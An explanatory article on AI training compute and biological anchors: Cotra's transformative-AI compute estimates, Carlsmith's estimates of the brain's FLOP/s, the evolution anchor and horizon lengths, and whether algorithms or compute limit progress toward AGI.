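# AI training compute, biological estimates for AGI, and whether algorithms are the bottleneck

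## The question and its units

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since the 1990s, forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing a machine with general intelligence would need. They had no such machine to measure, so they based their estimates on the human brain, and later on the evolution that produced it. These estimates are called biological anchors.

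*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a central estimate of roughly 1e24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) for the computation a human brain performs from birth to about age 32. The largest known training run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5e26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. That is about 500 times the brain's total, but Grok 4 cannot do everything a capable adult can.

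The gap has several possible explanations. The brain estimate may be too low. A newborn's brain may hold the results of a great deal of "computation" by evolution, which the 1e24 leaves out. Or present training methods may get much less out of each operation than a brain does, in which case AI now needs better algorithms more than it needs more computing power. Both numbers are also uncertain. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called her report's quantitative estimates "very much in flux", and Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

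### Totals, rates and powers of ten

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a computing job, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measure its speed. Cotra calculated the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP by multiplying an assumed brain speed of 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years.

Nvidia specifies its H100, the chip that xAI used for Grok 4, at 1,979 teraFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2e15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses this as its reference figure. At that advertised speed, one chip works at twice the central estimate for the brain and would perform 1e24 FLOP in 16 years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is 28,000 years on one chip or about 100 days on 100,000 chips. At full speed, those hours would have yielded nearly 1.8e27 FLOP,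 so a total of 5e26 implies that the chips averaged a little under 30 percent of their advertised speed. A shortfall is expected because chips in a large run spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and training often uses more precise numbers, which take longer to process.

A data centre likewise has a speed, and the total computation it performs depends on how long it runs. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 23 times a month.

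Writers easily mix up the two units because "FLOPs", with a small s, is usually a plural, while "FLOPS", with a capital S, usually means "per second". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about training runs of 1e27 "FLOPs", uses the term for a total. In a footnote to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe training compute thresholds as counts of "floating-point operations per second", a rate that cannot measure the total compute used in a training run.

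An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The increase from 1e24 to 5e26 is 2.7 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the range of the forecasts. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said that her model's estimate of the compute needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Changing the estimate of the brain's speed by a factor of ten moves a forecast that wide rather little.

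### Training a model and running it

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, over very many examples until the model performs well. Each use of the finished model takes additional computation, but much less than training.

Older forecasts missed this difference. Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s, writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's FLOP/s, followed the falling price of computers, and expected general machine intelligence once a computer that matched the brain's FLOP/s cost around $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. But a computer fast enough to run a brain-like program doesn't help without the program, and Cotra's main addition was to estimate how much computation it would take to find that program.

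Cotra measured the compute needed to run a model per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. If a person reads three words in a second, a model that reads 3,000 words has processed a thousand subjective seconds' worth of text. Under the hypotheses she weighted most heavily, the model she had in mind needs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second to run. Training it takes between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, depending on how much it must process before it gets feedback on how well it did. Even 1e31 FLOP would be enough to run the finished model at human speed for about 30 million years.

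A brain learns while it runs, so its compute can't be divided into training and running. The 1e24 FLOP estimate therefore covers both running a brain for 32 years and, if one ignores what evolution contributed, training it. Cotra's adjusted estimate for a machine trained with 2020 algorithms is about 1,000 times higher.

### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Definitions vary in strictness. The economists Trammell and Korinek require it to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, while Sarma and colleagues require only that it do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

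Cotra defines transformative AI, the "TAI" in her report's title, as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measures this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She based the factor of ten on the Industrial Revolution itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she put growth at roughly 0.1 percent a year before it and 1 percent after. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a lower bar from the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who require total-factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, to grow at no less than three to five times its historical rate.

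Transformative AI could come before AGI. As a reference point, Cotra imagined a "virtual human", software that does a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the worker. She thought this would be enough for transformation but not strictly necessary, since a model with superhuman strengths in some areas and gaps in others might be enough, even if it were somewhat less capable than a person overall. Transformative AI could also come well after AGI, because a machine in one laboratory has not yet changed the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, though they doubt that software will always be so slow. The choice of target can change a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people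 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI, but popular comparisons often treat her estimate as one for AGI. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on her report, Open Philanthropy had asked her when "human-level AI" would arrive. Sarma and colleagues, in a text largely drafted by language models and then checked by researchers, give her median of about 2050 as a date for "AGI arrival". If a model can be transformative while still lacking some human abilities, Cotra's compute figures are more likely to be too low for AGI than too high. Substituting AGI also makes the forecast harder to test, because statistical offices measure economic growth every quarter, while there is no agreed way to measure AGI.

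### Why anyone would start from biology

Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report describes her use of the brain as a "proof of concept": the brain is a physical object that has general intelligence and performs a finite amount of computation, so some finite amount is enough. Forecasters of solar panels or batteries can extrapolate from earlier ones, but there are no earlier AGIs to extrapolate from. The argument assumes that what matters in a brain is computation that a chip could also perform. It shows that some arrangement of that computation works, but not what the arrangement is or what it would take to find it. It also leaves open where to start counting. Cotra's rough total is 1e24 FLOP counting from birth and 1e41 FLOP counting from the first animals with neurons, a difference far bigger than any plausible error in estimates of the brain's speed.

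### Effective compute

What a trained model can do depends on how much compute went into training it and on how well the algorithms used that compute. (It depends on data as well, which many estimates fold into the algorithms.) The simplest way to put the two on one scale is to treat a better algorithm as if it were extra compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a base year

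If the base year is 2020 and researchers later reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10, and a run of 1e26 FLOP has an effective compute of 1e27 FLOP. A laboratory can double its effective compute by doubling the size of the run or by finding a method twice as efficient.

Cotra's forecast uses the same separation. She first asked how much compute a transformative model would take to train with 2020 algorithms. Then she projected when someone could afford it, as algorithms improved, chips became cheaper and budgets grew.

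The formula is crude because its single multiplier implies that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, and that enough compute can always make up for a missing idea. Anyone who believes that present methods would never reach AGI at any scale has to reject the formula.

It does describe real cases that are less extreme. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. This is one outsider's reading of one skill, but it is what one would expect when a rival has better methods and less compute.

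In 2022 there were nonetheless good reasons to treat compute as the most important factor, and Epoch AI's guide lists several. Many successful deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to use them. Training compute had grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012, though the comparison is weaker than it looks because the 44-fold figure came from computer vision alone. Performance also improved regularly with scale. The guide adds that compute is easy to measure, while "algorithms" have no standard unit. That makes compute more convenient to study, but it isn't evidence of what holds AI back.

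### Two senses of "bottleneck"

People who call algorithms the bottleneck may be making either of two claims. The sufficiency claim is that the world already has enough compute in principle, because some training method would produce AGI within 5e26 FLOP, and that something else is missing. People usually take the missing piece to be an algorithm, though Cotra told Filan that suitable data and training environments might also be lacking when the compute was affordable. The marginal claim concerns what to spend on next, and holds that one more unit of algorithmic work now yields more than one more unit of compute. Brain estimates are relevant to the sufficiency claim but have almost no bearing on the marginal claim, which depends on the price of chips and the productivity of researchers.

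An example with invented numbers shows how one claim can be true while another is false. Suppose that the best possible method would reach AGI with 1e24 FLOP and that today's methods would need 1e29. A laboratory has finished a training run of 5e26 FLOP. It has 500 times the compute it would need if it knew the best method, so the sufficiency claim is true.

Suppose the laboratory then gets a second budget equal to the cost of that run. Spending it on compute would double the next run to 1e27 FLOP, and so double effective compute. If the money went to research instead, the resulting method would on average be only 1.3 times as efficient, because nobody knows which method is best and most experiments fail. Compute is therefore the better purchase, and the marginal claim is false in this example, even though the laboratory has had enough compute for AGI all along.

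The answer also changes with scale. Once the laboratory's runs have grown to 1e28 FLOP, the same sum adds only 5 percent to the next run's compute, while a method 1.3 times as efficient still has the effect of adding 30 percent. Research is now the better purchase, although what is possible in principle has not changed. The marginal claim can also be true when the sufficiency claim is false. If even the best method required 1e32 FLOP, present compute would fall far short, but the laboratory might still gain more for years by hiring researchers than by buying compute. In practice, the two kinds of spending overlap, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

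## How much computation a human brain performs

Cotra's lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP assumes a brain speed of 1e15 FLOP/s, which no instrument can measure. Her forecast drew on a study by her colleague Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He suspects that the people he reached leaned towards low estimates.

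He tried four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part of the brain whose function machines can copy, working out what the brain's energy supply allows, and comparing the brain's internal communication with a computer's. He trusts the first most and finds its range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his own judgment, and the field has no consensus. They assume the computer has enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy.

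### Counting spikes at synapses

The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, down a fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each spike slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and learning changes these strengths.

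The mechanistic method gives each of these events a cost in arithmetic:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × firings per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 1e14 and 1e15. Carlsmith cites a best guess of 0.1 to 2 firings per second for the average firing rate, and uses 0.1 to 1 himself. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 firings per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, so even a rate of 2 looks too high. Many older estimates assumed about 100.

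The FLOP per spike is harder to estimate. If all that matters is that the spike raises or lowers a voltage, one addition is enough. The addition needn't be very precise, since most estimates give a synapse only a few bits' worth of distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. But a synapse's effect also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for that alone. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP to cover whatever else the simple model misses.

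The lowest values give 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s. The highest give 1e15 × 2 × 100 = 2e17 FLOP/s, or 1e17 with Carlsmith's top firing rate of 1 per second. Middle values, such as 3e14 synapses, 0.3 firings per second and 10 FLOP per spike, give about 1e15 FLOP/s. The FLOP per spike affects the result of this formula most because it varies by a factor of 100, compared with 20 for the firing rate and 10 for the number of synapses.

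The formula also implicitly assumes that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving, and this assumption matters more than any of the three. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that means 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of operations per update. Carlsmith regards the wasted computation on silent synapses as an engineering problem, since the brain's performance doesn't seem to require it.

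### What a single neuron does

The formula also leaves out the neuron's own "decision" to fire. Neurons are at least a thousand times scarcer than synapses, so this looks negligible at first. But if a model has to work out every millisecond whether each neuron fires, the total catches up, and it then depends on how complicated a neuron is. Carlsmith scaled several neuron models up to 100 billion cells:

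| Model of one neuron | FLOP needed | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 per millisecond | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 per 0.1 millisecond | 1e17 |
| Seven-layer neural network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | about 1e7 per millisecond | 1e21 |
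| The detailed cortical neuron itself, with its branches | perhaps 1e10 per millisecond | perhaps 1e24 |

The choice of model can therefore change the estimate by up to eleven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than the task requires.

The best evidence against Carlsmith's estimate is the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network that large only because of one type of receptor. When they removed its effects from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. If the brain's work depends on what that receptor adds, each neuron does a substantial amount of computation. Carlsmith calls the result suggestive but gives it limited weight, because it was a single unpublished study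 when he wrote and because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might exist. Also, needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't show that the neuron does that much computation, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

Other evidence favours simple neurons. Poirazi and colleagues accounted for 94 percent of the variation in a detailed neuron model's output with a two-layer network, and for 82 percent with a single layer. Carlsmith credits another argument, based on the cell's shape, to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic. A neuron collects its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can process signals before they reach the cell body. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold, which takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead sorted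 onto 10 branches, each with its own threshold, the total rises only to 1,120, because a tree has few places where signals can combine. The argument is weaker if each branch must recompute its threshold every millisecond while spikes arrive rarely. A hundred or more branches per neuron could then raise the computation required a hundredfold.

Neuroscientists can't yet settle how much computation the brain performs. In most parts of the brain, nobody knows what a circuit is for, so nobody can check whether it would still work with simplified neurons. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor in which they could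 observe and alter everything. They found structure in the data but no useful explanation of how the chip processes information.

Experts' views then depend a good deal on where they start. Some start with a simple model that has worked somewhere and ask for proof that more detail matters, while others start with the full biological detail and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Carlsmith's range follows from the first approach, which seems more reasonable for making a best guess, though the worm is a reason to be cautious about how likely that guess is to be right.

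### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method estimates how much computation a computer would need to do the job of a brain part whose function is known, then scales that up to the whole brain, without needing to settle what happens inside neurons. The classic example is the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Carlsmith reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the retina's work at 1e9 calculations per second and the whole brain's at 1e14, which treats the brain as equivalent to 100,000 retinas. The whole-brain estimate is a tenth of the figure Cotra used and well inside the mechanistic range.

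Both steps of Moravec's method are questionable. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely one way, which is unusual, so it may not be representative of the rest of the brain. It also isn't clear that 1e9 calculations per second reproduce everything the retina does. Later researchers trained neural networks to predict how real retinal cells respond to natural images, and by Carlsmith's count such networks take at least 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. About a million fibres leave each eye, so at that rate one retina would need 1e13 FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and his multiplier would give 1e18 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, and a network trained to imitate a cell may well be far bigger than it has to be.

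Drexler compared AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate with the brain's performance on similar tasks, and concluded in 2019 that 1e15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. His method requires guessing how much of the brain each task uses. Carlsmith also considered the visual cortex, which presents the same difficulty because nobody has a full account of what it computes. He takes the evidence from it as a weak sign that his mechanistic range is not far too low.

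### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a ceiling. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information costs a minimum of energy, which depends on temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg (2016), whose calculation Carlsmith cites, divided that power by the minimum and arrived at no more than about 2e22 bit-erasing operations per second. (He took the minimum as 1.3e-21 joules. The standard formula at body temperature gives about 3e-21, which would lower the ceiling to 7e21.)

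The ceiling rules out the highest estimates, but the brain may operate far below it. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If the same ratio held for the whole brain, Sandberg's ceiling would fall to between 2e14 and 2e17 operations per second, close to the mechanistic range, although a bit operation and a FLOP are different units. The brain could also exceed the ceiling in principle, because Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that the brain's work requires more FLOP/s than the limit allows.

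The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information, which is a large part of what both brains and computers do. Engineers rate supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the speed at which a machine follows links through a large network. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that the brain performs 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS. The group also looked at eight supercomputers, which achieved a little under two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

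The weak point is the ratio of arithmetic to communication. Supercomputer designers chose it for their own purposes, and brains did not evolve under pressure to match it. AI Impacts did not investigate how similar the ratio is in brains and supercomputers, and Carlsmith did not vet the method.

### Simulating a brain and matching it

Published estimates span a much wider range than Carlsmith's. The collection by AI Impacts runs from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, though the group had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015 and finds some of the entries hard to believe. The high figures mostly come from estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated this at several levels of detail: 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 with the electrical behaviour of the cells, and 1e25 with their chemistry. Participants at a workshop on brain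 emulation considered these three levels the most plausible. According to Carlsmith, Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate was 1e43 FLOP/s, for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules.

Most of this spread comes from whether an estimate is for simulating a brain or for matching its performance. A simulation reproduces what the brain's parts do, down to some chosen level of detail, while matching performance only requires the same outputs for the same inputs. The two can require very different amounts of computation, as programs that imitate old video game consoles show. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Programs that imitated it well enough to play the games ran on ordinary 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. A program that reproduced its behaviour faithfully needed a processor of about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the original's speed, though players would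 seldom notice the difference.

An estimate such as 1e25 FLOP/s is therefore no evidence that machine intelligence needs that much computation. It would matter if people understood the brain too poorly to leave out any detail, so that simulating all of it was the only way to build such a machine.

### Could a gaming card do it?

The low end of the mechanistic range assumes 1e14 synapses, each receiving one spike every ten seconds, and one FLOP per spike. That gives 1e13 FLOP/s, about an eighth of what Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform (about 8.3e13 FLOP/s). A program that used the brain's methods without copying its neurons might need even less. Brains use some of their computation for smell and other functions that an artificial scientist could do without, and some of their circuitry may exist only to compensate for slow nerve signals.

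The card reaches this arithmetic speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that most neurons have no connection to most others. If a programmer fills the gaps with zeros to suit the card, there may be 1e15 connections to process. At 100 updates per second, that takes 1e17 FLOP/s, over a thousand times what the card can deliver.

Memory is also an obstacle, because one byte for each of 1e14 synapses is 100 terabytes, and the card holds 24 gigabytes. The single-card argument therefore works only if the brain's knowledge takes up far less space than its synapses. Comparing the brain with language models gives one guess at the size. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores the kind of information that language models also store, such as vocabulary and facts about the world. If that compresses to about 1e10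 bits, the whole cortex holds a little over 10 gigabytes.

That guess is probably too low. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and the text alone would take roughly 3 gigabytes even with good compression. A safer allowance is 100 gigabytes, which would not fit on one card but would fit on five. A learner may also need much more room than its finished knowledge takes up, because it must track many possibilities that turn out to be wrong. A small group of consumer cards is a defensible guess for running a human-level program at human speed, if someone finds such a program.

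### What the brain's example leaves open

Carlsmith compares his task to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area, an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks, or working out how many bricks would replace its steel, gives a number that is enough but not necessarily the smallest that would hold, because nobody has shown that the old bridge was efficient. His FLOP/s figures likewise estimate a sufficient amount of computation, which may be more than the minimum. The central figure would be enough for someone who knew how to use it as well as a brain does.

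A different algorithm could need much less computation. Superhuman chess programs use networks with probably fewer than 50 million adjustable parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. But evolution never selected brains for chess, and the same reduction may not be possible for tasks that brains do well. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. If so, no algorithm could do everything a brain does with very much less computation.

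A different algorithm could also need much more computation, and neuroscience gives no upper limit on how much. Carlsmith distinguishes the FLOP/s that would be enough for some possible program from the FLOP/s needed by a program that engineers could find, and he estimates only the first.

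## From brain estimates to training budgets: the six biological anchors

In a July 2020 draft report, Cotra tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model if researchers were limited to the algorithms and network designs of 2020, but had two to five years to work out how to use them and all the data they wanted. She made six estimates, each starting from a different biological quantity, and divided most of her probability among them. The lowest has a median of about 1e27 FLOP and the highest about 1e41.

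### A human lifetime

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run and starts from the raw figure of 1e24 FLOP (1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds). That was modest even in 2020, since training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had taken about 1e23 FLOP in 2019.

Cotra put the median for a machine about 1,000 times higher, at 1e27, partly because existing models needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text. She also expected a transformative model to need ten times the brain's computation for each second of experience. Because bigger models also need more data, a tenfold increase in size raises training compute about a hundredfold.

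Her third reason drew on Paul Christiano's finding that human artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts when running, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. A brain's speed is like an artefact's energy use when running, while the computation of a whole childhood is more like the cost of manufacture. Finally, babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects. Researchers would have to build that knowledge in by trial and error, or the model would have to use compute to learn it.

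These reasons all support a higher estimate, but together they don't establish a factor of 1,000. The ones about data and size partly overlap, and only Christiano's comparison gives a figure for the whole gap, with 1,000 at its low end. Cotra says she chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily". Her uncertainty around it has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher values. The factor of 1,000 is in effect her guess at how much less efficiently 2020 methods learn than a brain does, assuming a human lifetime is the right comparison.

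She doubted that so little compute would be enough, but she could see two ways it might be. A model 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain might be transformative if it could learn from tasks that gave feedback within seconds. Or researchers might build a brain-sized model that learned from far less data than any known method required, though she knew of no plausible way to do that within a few years. Anyone who thinks a better algorithm is what's missing is relying on something like this second possibility.

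### All of evolution

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, on the view that training might have to repeat what natural selection did. Cotra dates those animals to about 600 million years (roughly 1e16 seconds) ago.

For the amount of computation going on at any one time, she looked to worms. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive today, and she allowed each of them 10,000 FLOP/s, since the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. So 1e21 worms perform 1e25 FLOP/s between them. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s perform 7e24, which is nearly as much, but people have existed for only a tiny part of the period, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. The total is therefore

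1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

Cotra expected researchers to search more efficiently than evolution did. The size of an animal population depends on what its habitat can support, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because intelligent animals can still die by accident. She still left the median at 1e41 to make a rough allowance for things she had not counted, such as the precursors of neurons.

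Trained models already get much more out of each operation than evolution did. If evolution ran at 1e25 FLOP/s, AlphaStar's whole training run used as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) makes the same point about GPT-4, whose training took about 2e25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or two seconds of evolution. Comparisons like these support treating 1e41 FLOP as a soft ceiling rather than a likely requirement.

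### Checking the ceiling against sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to bound the evolution anchor using physics. They started from a calculation by Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year. He converted the energy into bit operations using Landauer's minimum, then made large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that played no part in evolution. He arrived at 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

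Living things use far more energy to compute than Landauer's minimum, so Ahuja and Schmidt instead based their estimate on the energy a person uses per FLOP. They reasoned that a joule of sunlight must, on average, have produced less computation than a joule in a human being. This gave upper bounds of 6e40 FLOP counting only the brain's energy use and 2e40 counting the whole body's. Their best guesses were lower, at 9e37 and 2e37.

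The upper bounds are close to Cotra's 1e41 FLOP, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks. Converting the full energy budget for a billion years at the brain's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s for 20 watts gives 2e47 FLOP. Reducing that to the upper bounds takes further deductions of more than six orders of magnitude, presumably for sunlight that wasn't used for computation, and nobody can measure those deductions well. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves warn that this conversion from energy to FLOP might be fundamentally flawed.

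### The missing environment

A nervous system responds to its surroundings, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating the surroundings too. Nuño Sempere objected that the 1e41 figure includes only the neurons. Jennifer Lin added that the simulated animals would need bodies to sense and act, and that evolution searched a much wider range of brain designs than machine-learning researchers do.

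How much this matters depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt used Sempere's examples to calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would add 5e27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer model of the atmosphere would add 4e29. Both are negligible next to 1e41. But a blogger who wanted to simulate every molecule in every organism estimated 1e60 FLOP, even at an implausibly low one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve before giving up.

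Suppose simulating the environment took as much compute as simulating all the neurons, which would only double the anchor. The environment's 1e25 FLOP/s, spread over the Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, would provide 2e12 FLOP/s for every plot ten metres square, about four times what Minecraft needs. That seems enough for landscapes and large animals, but it would not be enough if every worm needed detailed surroundings of its own, because each worm's share would be only 10,000 FLOP/s. The objection is therefore serious only if intelligence arose from fine physical or biological detail.

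The evolution anchor may also be too low because evolution on Earth may have been unusually lucky. We necessarily live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it failed to evolve on nearly every other planet. Erdil estimated that correcting for this could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, but he also gave a reason why no correction might be needed. In the model he used, the very improbable steps in evolution are spaced fairly evenly, which puts the last of them about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the past 10 million years, they were probably not among the improbable steps.

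### A network the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her weight on three anchors that have less to do with biological history. They start from a neural network of roughly the brain's power and ask what it would cost to train such a network by the methods of 2020. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, also in subjective seconds, the model must go through before it gets a signal about whether it did well. The bracketed term is the number of horizons needed for training, which grows with P, the number of parameters. She estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8 from the behaviour of existing models, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many horizons.

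Her central value for F is 1e16, ten times the brain's speed. To get from F to the number of parameters, she needed to estimate how many FLOP each parameter uses per second. In common designs, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. She guessed that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, a range that fits how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and dividing F by that gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Her central value is 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

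With those values, the number of lessons is 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14. That is roughly two for every parameter. If each lesson lasts 32 seconds, the training run comes to

1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

The model would go through about 660 million years of subjective experience during training, so it would have to run far faster than real time, in many copies at once. If each lesson lasts a year, the total is a million times larger, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

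Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the possibilities into three ranges and, within each, gave every factor of ten the same probability:

| Anchor | Horizon length | Middle value | FLOP from central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
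| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

Her medians are 2 to 20 times lower than the simple products, probably because she combined wide and sometimes lopsided distributions instead of single numbers. This gap is much smaller than the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long medians. Readers who accept everything else in the formula can still reach very different conclusions if they disagree about H.

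### How long the lessons have to be

The case for long horizons starts from the premise that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, whether to replace people across the economy or to do research faster than people can follow. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples and learns far more slowly than a person. Its efficiency had not improved dramatically in decades of use, and Cotra doubted that anyone would design a replacement by hand that learned as well as a human.

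Her alternative was to use the slow method to find a model that learns quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar in producing brains that learn quickly. But judging which of two brains is the better learner may take as long as an animal takes to grow up and use what it has learned. Generations in human ancestry probably lasted months or years, so she took horizons of that length as the naive assumption.

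She tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. (Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but the answer fits 3e9.) No one had yet built such a model, but at that price, its absence was little evidence about whether the approach could work.

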